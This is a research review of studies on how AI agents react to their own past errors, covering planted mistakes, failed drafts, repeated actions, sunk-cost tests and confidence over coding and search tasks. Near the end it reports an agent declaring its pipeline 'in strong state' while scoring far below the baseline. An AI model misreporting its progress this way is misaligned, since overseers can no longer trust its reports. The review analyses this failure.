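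When Serval put a reminder of the true count before every message, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps. The reminder came from a program that had access to the true count, and a working agent may not have such a program. The result is compatible with self-conditioning, since Serval planted one wrong value in a very easy task, while Sinha and colleagues put errors in as much as the whole history.

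Serval's ledger also suggests that earlier errors don't cause every late decline. The model had to recognise codes it had seen before, and its chance of a first mistake in this part of the task rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. The rise remained when Serval counted only steps that followed an error-free record, with 3 mistakes in 2,682 such steps before step 200 and 5 in 385 after it. These mistakes are few, but self-conditioning can't have caused them. A more likely cause is the growing number of codes to remember.

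### Why reasoning protected the Qwen3 models

Qwen3 models can run with or without reasoning, the extended working that developers train some models to write before they answer. With reasoning on, the planted errors did not change accuracy at turn 100 of the running-sum task, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching the right answer, which may weaken its tendency to continue the text in its context. Alternatively, the model may treat each turn as a new problem because its reasoning from earlier turns is no longer in the context.

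The evidence for the role of training comes from Gemma 3 models, which still self-conditioned when they wrote out their steps because of a prompt rather than special training. But these models also had all their earlier steps in the context, because they stopped writing out steps when the researchers removed the earlier ones. They differed from the Qwen3 reasoning models both in training and in whether earlier steps stayed in the context, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

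The researchers found more direct evidence for the fresh start in the Qwen3 models' reasoning, which contained no references to earlier answers. The models could add up the total again without those answers because the words and the dictionary were still in the context. Models without reasoning also did better when the program showed them only the most recent turns. Both observations suggest that past errors don't harm a model that doesn't use them, but they don't show what happens when a reasoning model would benefit from reading its earlier attempts.

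### Failed attempts at the same problem

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two failed drafts and asked them to solve the same problem. They use the term contextual drag for cases where a failed solution in the context leads a model to write new solutions with a similar structure. The eight tasks were four sets of competition mathematics, two multiple-choice exams, a test of reasoning about code, and the Game of 24.

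The researchers took drafts from the three open models that did best on each task, to avoid obviously poor ones. They kept only problems on which these models had produced at least two right and two wrong answers. They prompted the model to check the draft step by step, declare it correct or incorrect, and then write a correct solution.

Most of the open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points of accuracy on the mathematics problems. On ten problems from the 2024 AIME, one failed draft cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, from 51.9% to 17.5%. GPT-5's accuracy on the same problems fell from 88.8% to 88.1%, a difference of one attempt in 160, since each model made 16 attempts per problem. GPT-5 lost more on problems from the 2025 AIME, where its accuracy fell from 87.5% to 81.7%, and on problems from another 2025 competition, where it fell from 91.1% to 84.8%.

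The comparison probably makes GPT-5 look better than it should. All the drafts came from open models that are weaker at these problems, so GPT-5 may have spotted their mistakes easily. GPT-5's own failed drafts would be a harder test. A few weak models improved after reading failed drafts, which may have contained useful steps from better models. On one set of problems, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama rose from 5.1% to 9.8% after reading two failed drafts.

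Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to test whether new solutions resembled the drafts. A solution to this puzzle can be drawn as a tree, with the four numbers at the tips and the arithmetic operations where the branches join. The tree edit distance between two solutions is the smallest number of items that must be inserted, deleted or relabeled to turn one tree into the other. For example, with the numbers 1, 4, 6 and 8, the failed attempt (8 − 4) × (6 − 1) gives 20 instead of 24. Changing the second minus sign to a multiplication sign gives the correct solution, (8 − 4) × (6 × 1), so the distance between the two is 1.

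Models wrote solutions closer to a failed draft when they had read it than when they had no draft. The prompt had allowed them to reuse sound ideas, but the pattern remained when the researchers removed this permission. Staying close to a failed attempt can be right, as the example shows, so the evidence of harm is that accuracy fell on the same puzzles. Qwen3-32B's accuracy dropped from 78.5% with no draft to 43.4% with one and 25.5% with two.

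GPT-OSS-20B's answers also got worse when it repeatedly revised them with the latest answer in context each time, while a majority vote among independent answers improved as the number of answers grew. The revision test is closer to an agent's situation because the model wrote the drafts itself and was not told which were wrong.

### Where the protection of reasoning ends

Both studies tested Qwen3 models with reasoning on, but their results seem to conflict. A history full of wrong totals had no effect in the running-sum task, while one failed draft cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 65.0% to 41.3%. The explanations based on training and on deleted working can't resolve this by themselves, because Cheng and colleagues' Qwen3 models had also been through reinforcement learning and were also given drafts without the original working.

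The most likely explanation is that the earlier text is useful in a hard mathematics problem but not in the running sum. The prompt for the sum supplies the method, and the model can recalculate the total without using the wrong one. In the mathematics problem, the model has to find a method, and the draft contains one. The model may correct a faulty line of algebra but keep the approach that led to it, even if the approach itself is wrong.

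The prompts also differed, because Cheng and colleagues told their models to examine the draft, which makes it hard to ignore. When the prompt left out the instruction to check the draft but still presented it as something to consider, Qwen3-32B still solved only 43.8% of the AIME problems. Neither study varied only whether the earlier text contained a reusable method, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

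If this explanation is right, the risk that an agent's earlier errors lead to more errors depends on the kind of work it repeats. Processing 200 invoices is like the running-sum task, because past mistakes concern other items and a reasoning model can ignore them. But an agent on its fourth attempt at one bug has three failed drafts in its context and good reason to consult them.

Whether extended reasoning helps a model recover from an error within a single answer also depends on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that on tasks that reward step-by-step calculation, reasoning models recovered from errors in their working two to three times as often as models without extended reasoning. On LogiQA2, a logic test, the models without extended reasoning recovered more often and scored higher overall.

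### Repeated wrong answers in newer models

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on conversations in which the model appeared to have already given a wrong answer. The user then repeated the problem without objecting to the answer. Where possible, the researchers planted the mistake that the model made most often by itself. Five such turns reduced accuracy on coding problems by an average of 36%. Planted mistakes reduced accuracy on problems about shapes and their intersections by 37%.

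Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, also did worse on the shape problems. In Cheng and colleagues' study, one failed draft lowered the same model's score on the 2024 AIME problems only from 100% to 95%. The effect could be larger on the shape problems because Nam and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 2,048 tokens, or because they never suggested that the earlier answers might be wrong.

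In three small open models, accuracy fell further as more mistakes were planted. It fell by 10 to 42% after one mistake and by 24 to 62% after five. Problem difficulty explained little of the drop, since a model's success rate on a problem without planted mistakes was only weakly related to its success rate on the same problem with them.

Much of the increase in errors came from models copying earlier wrong answers. On GPQA-Diamond, a science exam with four options per question, Nam and colleagues inserted the same wrong option into the history ten times in a row. Across seven open models, between 75% and 99% of the wrong answers that followed were that option. Choosing among the wrong options at random would have produced about 33%. This kind of copying can't fully explain the running-sum results, because each turn of that task calls for a new number and the history contains no single wrong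 answer to repeat.

### Labelling the error

Cheng and colleagues tested whether contextual drag arises only because models fail to notice the error, in which case a clear warning would remove it. In the prompt, they repeatedly described the draft's final answer as incorrect and told the model not to copy it. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by four of the six models in this test.

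| Model | AIME 2024: no draft | AIME 2024: failed draft | AIME 2024: draft labelled wrong | Game of 24: no draft | Game of 24: failed draft | Game of 24: draft labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 78.3 | 41.6 | 74.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 25.0 | 77.3 | 56.9 | 62.6 |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 76.9 | 79.5 | 56.7 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 48.8 | 78.5 | 43.4 | 60.5 |

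The label usually helped, but none of these models did as well as it had without a draft. For GPT-OSS-20B, the label recovered most of the lost performance on the Game of 24 and none of it on the AIME problems. GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the label than without it on all four sets of competition mathematics. On the Game of 24, new solutions still resembled the draft.

MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, was the exception. Nemotron-32B answered 80.3% of the questions correctly with a labelled draft and 67.2% with no draft. The researchers attribute the difference to the exam's emphasis on knowledge over reasoning. A simpler reason may be that ruling out one of four options helps more than ruling out one of the many possible answers to a mathematics problem.

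Models did not reliably benefit from finding the error themselves. Cheng and colleagues separately examined runs in which a model had correctly judged the draft wrong. Nemotron-32B solved 93.3% of the AIME 2024 problems in these runs, more than it did without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B solved 28.5%, far below its 51.9% without a draft. Runs with a correct verdict should be ones in which the model was more likely to understand the problem, so GPT-OSS-20B's low score is strong evidence that a model can reject a draft and still do worse for having read it. Cleaning up the drafts recovered part of the loss, as did training the model to start again after rejecting a draft.

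Error messages had little effect on the much smaller models Gumaan tested, which had at most 1.7 billion parameters. Compared with a neutral reply, an error message made the models slightly more likely to repeat a failed tool call and slightly less likely to repeat a failed program.

Newer agents respond much more strongly to such messages. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) saved 319 unfinished tasks in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning grid, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue them. The models got 51% of the next few entries right when the record ended with a neutral note, and 66% when a note of the same length identified the mistake and gave the correct value. The scored entries usually included the faulty one, so part of the gain came from being given the answer. Cheng and colleagues'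 label, by contrast, never included the correct solution.

A second experiment used simulated everyday apps and varied only the message that followed an attempted change to a database. When the change had not taken effect, the two models completed 45% of tasks after a truthful failure message and 28% after a false report of success. When it had taken effect, they completed 49% after a truthful success message and 38% after a false report of failure. The study measured how well agents recover from an existing problem, so it doesn't establish whether the models make new errors more often after seeing old ones.

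A record without errors is not always the best one, because an agent needs to know about a mistake for as long as its effects remain. An error-free history gave the highest accuracy in the running-sum task, but that task had no files or databases in which a mistake could persist. When Pakhomov and colleagues rewrote the record to show the agent entering the correct value, the grid still held the wrong one, and the share of correct entries fell from 50% to 44%.

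## Why agents repeat actions that have failed

An agent can have an accurate record of a failure and still repeat the action that failed. Suppose the coding agent with the faulty date function edits the same line a fourth time, after three edits to it have left two tests failing. It may be copying its earlier edits. It may have misdiagnosed the fault, for example deciding that the code swaps day and month when the real problem is the time zone. Or it may be committed to the approach because it chose that approach and has already put work into it.

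When an agent tries the same failed edit for a fourth time, the edit looks the same whatever caused the repetition. To find the cause, experimenters have to change one feature of the agent's record of earlier attempts and see whether the repetition stops.

| Change to the record | If the agent is copying | If its diagnosis is wrong | If it is committed to its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace its earlier responses with a short list of attempts, results and suspected causes | Repeats less | Keeps repeating | Keeps repeating |
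| Correct the stated cause of the failure | Keeps repeating | Repeats less | Keeps repeating |
| Attribute the same work to another agent | Keeps repeating | Keeps repeating | Repeats less |

In real cases, several causes will often act together. For example, a wrong diagnosis leads to several similar edits, which give the model more text to copy. Deleting the whole record removes all these influences at once, so if the agent then recovers, the recovery doesn't show which one caused the repetition.

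### Copying earlier responses

*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term conversational inertia for an agent's tendency to copy the pattern of its own earlier responses. The researchers looked for signs of this tendency in the model's attention, the weights that set how much each earlier token contributes when the model writes a new one. They found that when writing the tenth token of a new response, for example, the model gave unusually high weight to tokens near the tenth position in earlier responses. This pattern is called diagonal attention because the high weights form a diagonal line on a grid with the new response along one side and an earlier one along the other.

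To measure it, the researchers took the weights from the model's final layer and averaged them over its attention heads, the parallel components that each compute their own set of weights. They then added up the weights that fell within five tokens of the diagonal. In symbols, this is roughly

D = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ Σⱼ A(i, k, j), counting only positions where |i − j| ≤ 5

Here A(i, k, j) is the weight that token i of the new response gives to token j of earlier response k, and n is the number of tokens in the new response. The researchers also totalled the weight on the system prompt, on all the agent's earlier responses, and on the user's messages, which in these tasks contain the results of the agent's actions.

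As the record grew, the agent's earlier responses received a steadily larger share of attention. The share for the user's messages stayed roughly level, and the system prompt's share fell. Some of the increase is automatic, because a longer record contains more earlier responses. But it also contains more results, and their share did not rise, so length alone does not obviously explain the increase.

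These patterns don't prove that the agent fails because it copies itself. If every response follows the same template, a model may attend to the matching position to get the format right. An agent that checks its last move to avoid repeating it would also attend to that position. In one of the researchers' maze examples, diagonal attention was strong even though the responses varied. Being stuck could also cause the diagonal attention, since an agent that is stuck for some other reason writes near-identical responses, whose matching positions line up. Wan and colleagues explicitly do not claim to have established the cause. They found that training that reduced diagonal attention also raised scores, but the training may have changed other behaviour too.

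Wan and colleagues provide more direct evidence by planting false histories. They started agents from the same square of a maze with the same goal, but with different records of their first four moves. One record was efficient (left, left, up, up) and the other went back and forth (right, left, right, left). After the back-and-forth opening, an agent that could see only its six latest steps reached the goal in 2 of 64 attempts (3.1%), each limited to 60 steps. It did much better after the efficient opening. The planted moves soon dropped out of view, so the agent must have continued the pattern with its own moves. When the program periodically cleared all but the latest step, the success rate after the back-and-forth opening rose to 32.8%.

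Copying explains this better than a wrong diagnosis does, because it is hard to think of a belief about the maze that would make stepping back and forth reasonable. Copying also fits Gumaan's finding that small models repeated a failed call about as often after an error message as after a neutral reply. But stronger models may copy less, since the frequency bias in the Gemma 2 models was much weaker in the largest one. Wan and colleagues tested only Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini.

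In one household task, an agent got an unexpected result and apparently concluded that the task was impossible. It then wrote "exit" at every step until the program cleared the agent's history. The first "exit" followed from the wrong conclusion, but the later ones could have come from that conclusion or from copying the earlier ones, and clearing the history removed both possible causes.

### Acting on a wrong diagnosis

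Some agents write down their diagnoses of failures, which makes the diagnoses easier to study. In Reflexion, a 2023 design, the model writes a short lesson, called a reflection, about what went wrong after each failed attempt. The program adds the reflection to the context and restarts the task. This works only if the model can tell why it failed. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, Reflexion solved 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without reflections.

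Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, looked for cases where it could not. They used public logs of Reflexion running GPT-3.5-turbo, an early model, on 134 of the household tasks in ALFWorld, with up to 15 attempts at each. They defined a Reflection Repetition Rate to find lessons that had stopped changing:

RRR = (reflections that nearly copy an earlier one) / (all reflections after the first)

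The researchers call an agent's memory frozen if at least half of its reflections after the first are near copies of earlier ones. A reflection counts as a near copy if a string-matching program scores its similarity to an earlier one at 0.85 or more out of 1. Of the 50 tasks that produced any reflections, 16 had frozen memory.

An agent could keep writing the same correct lesson, so a high rate doesn't show that the lesson is wrong. The researchers therefore checked whether each reflection named the task's object. None of the 121 reflections across the 16 frozen tasks did. One task was to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, but all 14 reflections discussed a tomato and a microwave. The correct instructions appeared at the start of every attempt, so the agent had the information it needed to notice the mistake. Copying may explain why the reflections hardly changed, but it doesn't explain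 why the agent first misidentified the task.

To test whether the reflections did any harm, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks and erased the agent's memory before each attempt. Two tasks that had taken seven and eight attempts with reflections now took one each. The agent failed the other 14 in all ten attempts allowed, which the researchers attribute to a lack of ability. But the paper is inconsistent about the original runs. According to the text, the agent solved none of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, but a table of the attempts needed to solve each task shows fewer than ten for ten of those 14. If the table is right, the agent solved these ten tasks with its reflections and failed them without, which would suggest that the reflections helped.

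Correcting the agent's diagnosis is a more specific test of whether a wrong diagnosis causes repetition than erasing it. The researchers wrote a program that listed the actions to which ALFWorld had replied "Nothing happens", and gave the list to the model before it wrote its reflection. The share of reflections naming the right object rose to 86%, though the new prompt also began by restating the task. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, including one it had failed with its memory erased. In that task, its early attempts had followed a search plan from a different room layout, and it found another lamp after the prompt listed the action that had failed. That task is the study's clearest example of a wrong diagnosis causing repetition, but it is only one case.

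Vague feedback makes a wrong diagnosis more likely. Even researchers disagree about what "Nothing happens" means. Dixit and colleagues treat it as a sign of failure, while Wan and colleagues say that in ALFWorld it means an action succeeded without a visible effect. Reflexion agents had frozen memory on 32% of ALFWorld tasks and 82% of WebShop tasks, where they learned only whether an attempt had succeeded. On HumanEval, where a test report shows which check failed, they had frozen memory on 17% of problems (4 of 23), though these tasks differ in other ways too. Even with a test report, the agent on one HumanEval problem blamed the same two variables in all nine reflections and never identified the input that triggered the fault.

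A better diagnosis doesn't guarantee success either. In a repeat of the ALFWorld test with GPT-4o-mini, all 142 reflections named the right object, but the model still solved only two of the 16 tasks. On one task, it wrote its reflections as numbered plans and then copied the planning text into its actions, which the environment rejected throughout nine attempts.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) shows that a wrong starting idea can also mislead recent models. Xiao and Yu tested ten models on questions about invented people and events, each with a small collection of documents to search. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it. This lowered accuracy by 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42.0 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, but had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

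The search records show that the models went wrong at different stages. GPT-5.6 Luna tended to include the suggested name in its searches, and the search tool ranked documents by matching words, so the share of runs in which Luna found any evidence against the suggestion fell by 55.5 percentage points. MiniMax M2.5 nearly always found such evidence, but when it opened a document that contradicted the suggestion, it still gave the suggested answer about 45% of the time. Adding another search result to the context could help Luna, but MiniMax misused evidence it already had.

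The suggestion came from a user, so some of the effect may be deference. When the models stated their own hypothesis before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent. An agent may therefore abandon its own guess more readily than a user's.

An agent can also make a wrong diagnosis before anything has failed. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) describes agents that settle on one reading of a task early and follow it to the end. It measures this by comparing a model's internal activations at the same step of repeated runs, and assumes that similar activations mean the runs have settled on the same reading. The measure doesn't show whether that reading is right. If the reading is wrong, the agent may treat every later error message as a detail to fix within the wrong plan.

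### Commitment to an earlier choice

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one chose it or has already invested in it. Money or effort that nobody can recover is a sunk cost, and it should not affect the next decision. Unlike the other causes, commitment depends on who made the choice or the investment, even if the evidence and the text are otherwise identical.

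Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested this with questions that had two possible answers, such as the latitude of a city. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, answered once and could then change its answer, usually after reading advice attributed to another model. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the prompt showed its first answer and 32.5% when the prompt hid it. When the advice contradicted the first answer, it changed 39.2% of the time with that answer shown and 85.0% with it hidden.

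The model could simply have been copying the answer it saw, so the researchers also had it pick the even number out of two, a task it could do perfectly. They sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong number. The model changed these planted answers 74.5% of the time and its own correct answers 8.8% of the time. A model that was only copying would have kept both equally often. The effect also disappeared when the prompt credited the displayed answer to another model, as expected if commitment was the cause.

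Xiao and Yu tried a similar comparison on longer tasks and found no such effect. They planted a record of ten searches that followed a dead end. In one task, the agent had to find which organisation the curator of an invented event had founded, and the planted searches were about the event's organising committee, which had no connection to the answer. A control record contained ten searches for irrelevant documents, with the same structure and almost the same length. They then counted the runs in which at least one new search returned mainly documents from the productive path.

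In eight of the nine models tested, fewer runs reached the productive path after the dead end than after the control record. For seven of those eight, the difference was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points. The eighth, Qwen3-Next, reached the productive path in all runs with no record, 87% with the control record and 23.5% with the dead end. Length therefore explains only 13 of the 76.5 points it lost. The other 63.5 could come from copying the dead-end search terms or from mistakenly believing that the committee mattered, and this design can't separate the two.

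To test whether agents persist because they are committed to their own work, the researchers presented the same searches as notes, described as either the agent's own work or a previous assistant's. They detected no difference in any of the ten models. Most models had found the productive path in more than 80% of runs even after the full dead-end record, so ownership may have had little room to affect the results. Qwen3-Next had been much more rigid, but it switched an estimated 8 percentage points less often when the work was described as a previous assistant's, the opposite of what commitment would predict.

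These results conflict with those of Kumaran and colleagues, and with the finding that the early Claude model's confirmation bias vanished when the prompt attributed its choices to someone else. In those two studies, the models chose between a few options, while Xiao and Yu's agents had to find a new line of search. Those two studies also used older models. No study has yet tested the same model on both kinds of task while varying whether earlier actions are attributed to the model or to someone else.

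### Investment decisions and role-play

Much of the evidence on escalation comes from adaptations of experiments on people. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) gave o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, a classic task from 1976. The model acted as an executive and put $10 million into one of a company's two divisions. It then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. People in the original study invested most in a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

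The model did the opposite. After bad results, it gave an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million to the division if it had chosen that division itself, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. After good results, the averages were $14.41 million and $14.19 million. The model's allocations thus depended strongly on the results, and if anything, it gave slightly less to a failing division it had chosen itself.

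Barkett and colleagues had two copies of the model discuss the decision over three rounds of messages. They report that pairs of equal peers escalated in 249 of 251 runs (99.2%), compared with 46.2% when one copy made the decision and the other advised. The peers may have reinforced each other's arguments. But all of these runs followed bad results, with none after good results for comparison, so it is unclear how far the failure influenced the peers. It is also unclear how much more they invested, because the table that should give the average allocation for each type of pair repeats the escalation rates instead.

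In the last experiment, the prompt cast the model as a finance executive who had championed one division for over two decades. The division was failing, and the executive's stock options depended on it. The executive was also going through a divorce, had a child's college tuition to pay, and risked losing their job and reputation. The model gave the failing division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget, and at least 60% in 97.45% of runs.

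This looks more like role-play than commitment. The model had made no earlier choice and invested nothing. It read about a character's past and made a decision that such a character might make. Given the stock options, supporting the division could even have been in the character's financial interest. The researchers compared the result with an even split, but they had no control prompt that described the same two divisions without the personal pressures, and they didn't test which pressures mattered. The answers also clustered, with at least a quarter of the 2,000 runs giving exactly 64.61% and at least another quarter giving 83.60%. The finding is weak evidence of how an agent responds to its own failures, though it may still matter to developers who give agents elaborate personas.

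*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B. Bose compared short scenarios with and without a sentence about past investment. In nine of twelve versions of the test, the sentence made no difference to how often the model continued the project. The largest difference was 1.9 points, compared with about 35 points in people. Naming the experiment in the prompt didn't produce the effect either. Yet when Bose named a famous experiment on conformity, the same model went from never following a mistaken group to following it in 83.3% of trials. So the model doesn't act out every psychological effect that a prompt names.

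However, the scenarios made the right decision easy by stating that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective. A model that stopped every time would show no sunk-cost effect here, but might still show one when the prospects were unclear. Results from one model also may not apply to others. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases using pairs of short scenarios, and found each bias in at least some of the models.

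### An agent that has spent hours on a plan

A short scenario testing for a sunk-cost effect describes past effort in a sentence. An agent that has worked on a plan for hours has its own reasoning, failed commands and half-finished files in its context, all of which could encourage copying or support a wrong diagnosis. So even if an agent shows no sunk-cost effect in the scenario, it might not abandon a failing plan in a long task. An agent that does persist for hours may do so for those reasons, without giving any weight to sunk costs.

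Past work can also be a good reason to continue, because it may have reduced the work that remains. Suppose an agent has spent three hours on one approach, and another hour has a 50% chance of finishing the job. Switching to another approach would take four hours and succeed 80% of the time. If the agent tries the extra hour first and switches only if it fails, it needs 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 more hours on average and succeeds 90% of the time, so continuing is better. But if the extra hour has only a 10% chance of success, trying it first takes 4.6 hours on average and raises the overall chance of success only from 80% to 82%. Neither calculation includes the three hours already spent. To detect a sunk-cost effect, a researcher has to vary the time already spent while keeping the remaining work and the chance of success the same.

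Few experiments test whether a model will give up progress it made itself. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) does so by adapting a game in which players choose one kind of sea animal and try to fill a net with it. Switching to another animal means giving up the progress made so far. People tend to keep filling the net long after another animal has become the better choice. Models resembled people to varying degrees, and most differed from the human average.

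Xiao and Yu also had agents do the unproductive work themselves, instead of planting a record of it. They rigged the early search results to lead the agent towards the dead end. Many runs ended before the agent reached an unrigged search, but the agents that got that far usually switched to the productive path. Those agents may have been the least inclined to stop early, and they were limited to 12 searches and document openings, far fewer than the hundreds of steps in a long job.

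## Confidence after success and after failure

Whether an agent should abandon a struggling plan depends on how likely the plan is to work, so it matters how the agent's estimate of that likelihood changes as results come in. Researchers have tracked such estimates over a series of paid coding contracts, during software repairs and during long web searches, but they have rarely isolated the effect of success.

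### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is well calibrated if its average predicted chance of success matches its actual success rate, so overconfidence is a failure of calibration. Discrimination is an agent's ability to predict higher chances of success for the tasks it will solve than for the tasks it will fail. An agent that solves 60% of its tasks and predicts a 60% chance of success for each is well calibrated, but its predictions don't help in choosing which tasks to attempt.

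The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means every success has a higher rating than every failure.

Suppose an agent solves two tasks that it rated at 90% and 60%, and fails three that it rated at 80%, 50% and 40%. The solved task has the higher rating in five of the six possible pairs of a solved task and a failed one, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The agent's average rating is 64% but it solved 40% of the tasks, so it is overconfident by 24 percentage points. Subtracting 24 points from every rating would remove the overconfidence but leave the AUROC at 0.83, because the order of the tasks would not change.

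An agent that becomes more cautious after failing may have learned nothing about which tasks it can do. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a similar shift in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* when they changed the instructions for reviewing finished software repairs. Asking GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs, instead of checking whether the repair was correct, lowered its confidence by 11 points on good repairs and 12 points on bad ones. This improved its calibration but not its discrimination, meaning its ability to tell good repairs from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell by 8 points on good repairs and 16 on bad ones, which suggests some gain in discrimination, though the difference was not statistically significant.

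It also matters when an agent is asked how confident it is. Before a task, it can judge only the task's difficulty and its own ability. During the task, it can also use the results so far, and afterwards it can inspect the finished work. An experiment on past successes and failures could measure confidence at any of these points, but measuring it before a new task gives the cleanest test, because the agent has not yet produced any work on that task to judge.

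### Nine coding contracts

In a contract experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave each model nine offers in a row to write a Python function. The model earned $1 if its code passed the tests and lost $1 if it failed. It answered each offer with one line, stating its chance of success and whether it accepted. If it accepted, it then wrote the code and learned the result. All earlier offers, decisions, code and results stayed in the context, along with the running profit.

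The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that they had all failed. They used all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so each contract had a 50% chance of being solvable whatever came before it.

Accepting everything earns 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $1 = $0 per contract on average, and declining everything also earns nothing. With perfect foresight, a model would accept only the solvable half and earn 0.5 × $1 + 0.5 × $0 = $0.50 per contract, or $4.50 over all nine. In general,

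average profit per contract = ½ (h − f)

where h is the share of solvable contracts that the model accepts and f is the share of unsolvable ones.

The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more contracts, and their profits rose substantially. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted about half of the contracts. GPT-4.1 accepted almost as many contracts at the end as at the start and made roughly zero profit. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. On the ninth contract, all the models still predicted success more than half the time.

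The profits rose even though the models got only a little better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones, and Sonnet 3.5 got no better. For example, a hypothetical model that accepts 98% of solvable contracts and 90% of unsolvable ones earns 4 cents per contract. If it ranks the contracts no better but requires a higher rating before accepting one, it might accept 65% of the solvable ones and 35% of the unsolvable ones, and would then earn 15 cents per contract.

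Small changes in confidence caused large changes in acceptance. To maximize average profit, a model should accept any contract with a better than even chance of success. Barkan and colleagues estimated the confidence above which each model accepted and found that the models were risk-averse, with thresholds above 50%. If a model's threshold is 80%, it accepts a contract when its estimate is 85% but refuses when its estimate falls to 75%, even though 75% is still far too optimistic.

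Some of the new caution may have come from the system prompt, which told models to take particular care to note past failures because a failure "indicates that you were overconfident". A model that declined more contracts after failing was following this instruction as well as responding to evidence. The experiment had no version without this sentence, so we don't know how much more cautious the failures alone would have made the models.

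An estimate above 50% after eight contracts can still be rational. An agent that starts with the Beta(8,2) prior used earlier in this report, then sees four successes and four failures, should estimate its chance of success on the ninth contract at 12/18, or 67%. GPT-4.1's estimates are harder to defend because they barely moved. The researchers turned off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task in its reasoning before stating its confidence.

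### Confidence during a software repair

In a separate experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic work on 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. After every tool call, up to a limit of 70, the model estimated its chance of succeeding. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they went. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Models with extended reasoning did no better than the others.

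The Sonnet models' discrimination improved in the early steps and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve, which separated those tasks from the rest, but it also rose slowly on the tasks they went on to fail. Several recovered some discrimination when the program asked for a final estimate after they had submitted their work.

This effect comes from progress through a task and doesn't show that success raises confidence. The average includes repairs that were going well and others that were going badly, and the researchers didn't control what the tool calls returned. By the fortieth call, an agent has read more files, made more edits and filled more of its context, whether or not any test has passed.

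An agent's confidence can grow without good results. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on machine-learning research, describes an agent that wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its method was scoring about 17 points and the standard method scored 3,395. The agent made its optimistic remarks after changing code or launching a job, before it had measured anything. The amount of text in the context may also affect confidence. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models gave the same piece of reasoning a higher confidence score, on average, when the context contained additional material.

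Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend. They ran agents on 100 harder repairs from SWE-bench Pro and had a separate copy of the same model estimate the chance of success at different points. The table shows the average estimates as percentages.

| Model | Actual success | Before | 25% through | 50% through | 75% through | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 70 | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 |
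| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 |

The agents' confidence fell as they worked on a repair, but their confidence in the finished repair was high again. The drop was about as large for successful repairs as for failed ones (46 points against 38 for Opus 4.5), so it was not a sign that the agents could tell which repairs would fail.

The assessors had reason to be more critical than the agents in the other study, because they were reading another agent's work and had been prompted to look for signs of confusion, which any unfinished repair is likely to contain. The studies also used different models and tasks, so it isn't clear what reversed the trend. But confidence doesn't always rise during a task, and in both studies it often changed without becoming more informative.

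### Predicting failure before the end

If an agent's confidence responded properly to its results, an early drop would predict failure. In August 2026, *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues) tested this with five open models on difficult questions, most of which required long web searches. The study recorded the confidence the models stated at each step and several measures based on the probabilities of the words they wrote. Halfway through a search, no measure had an average AUROC above 0.60. At the end, stated confidence reached 0.85.

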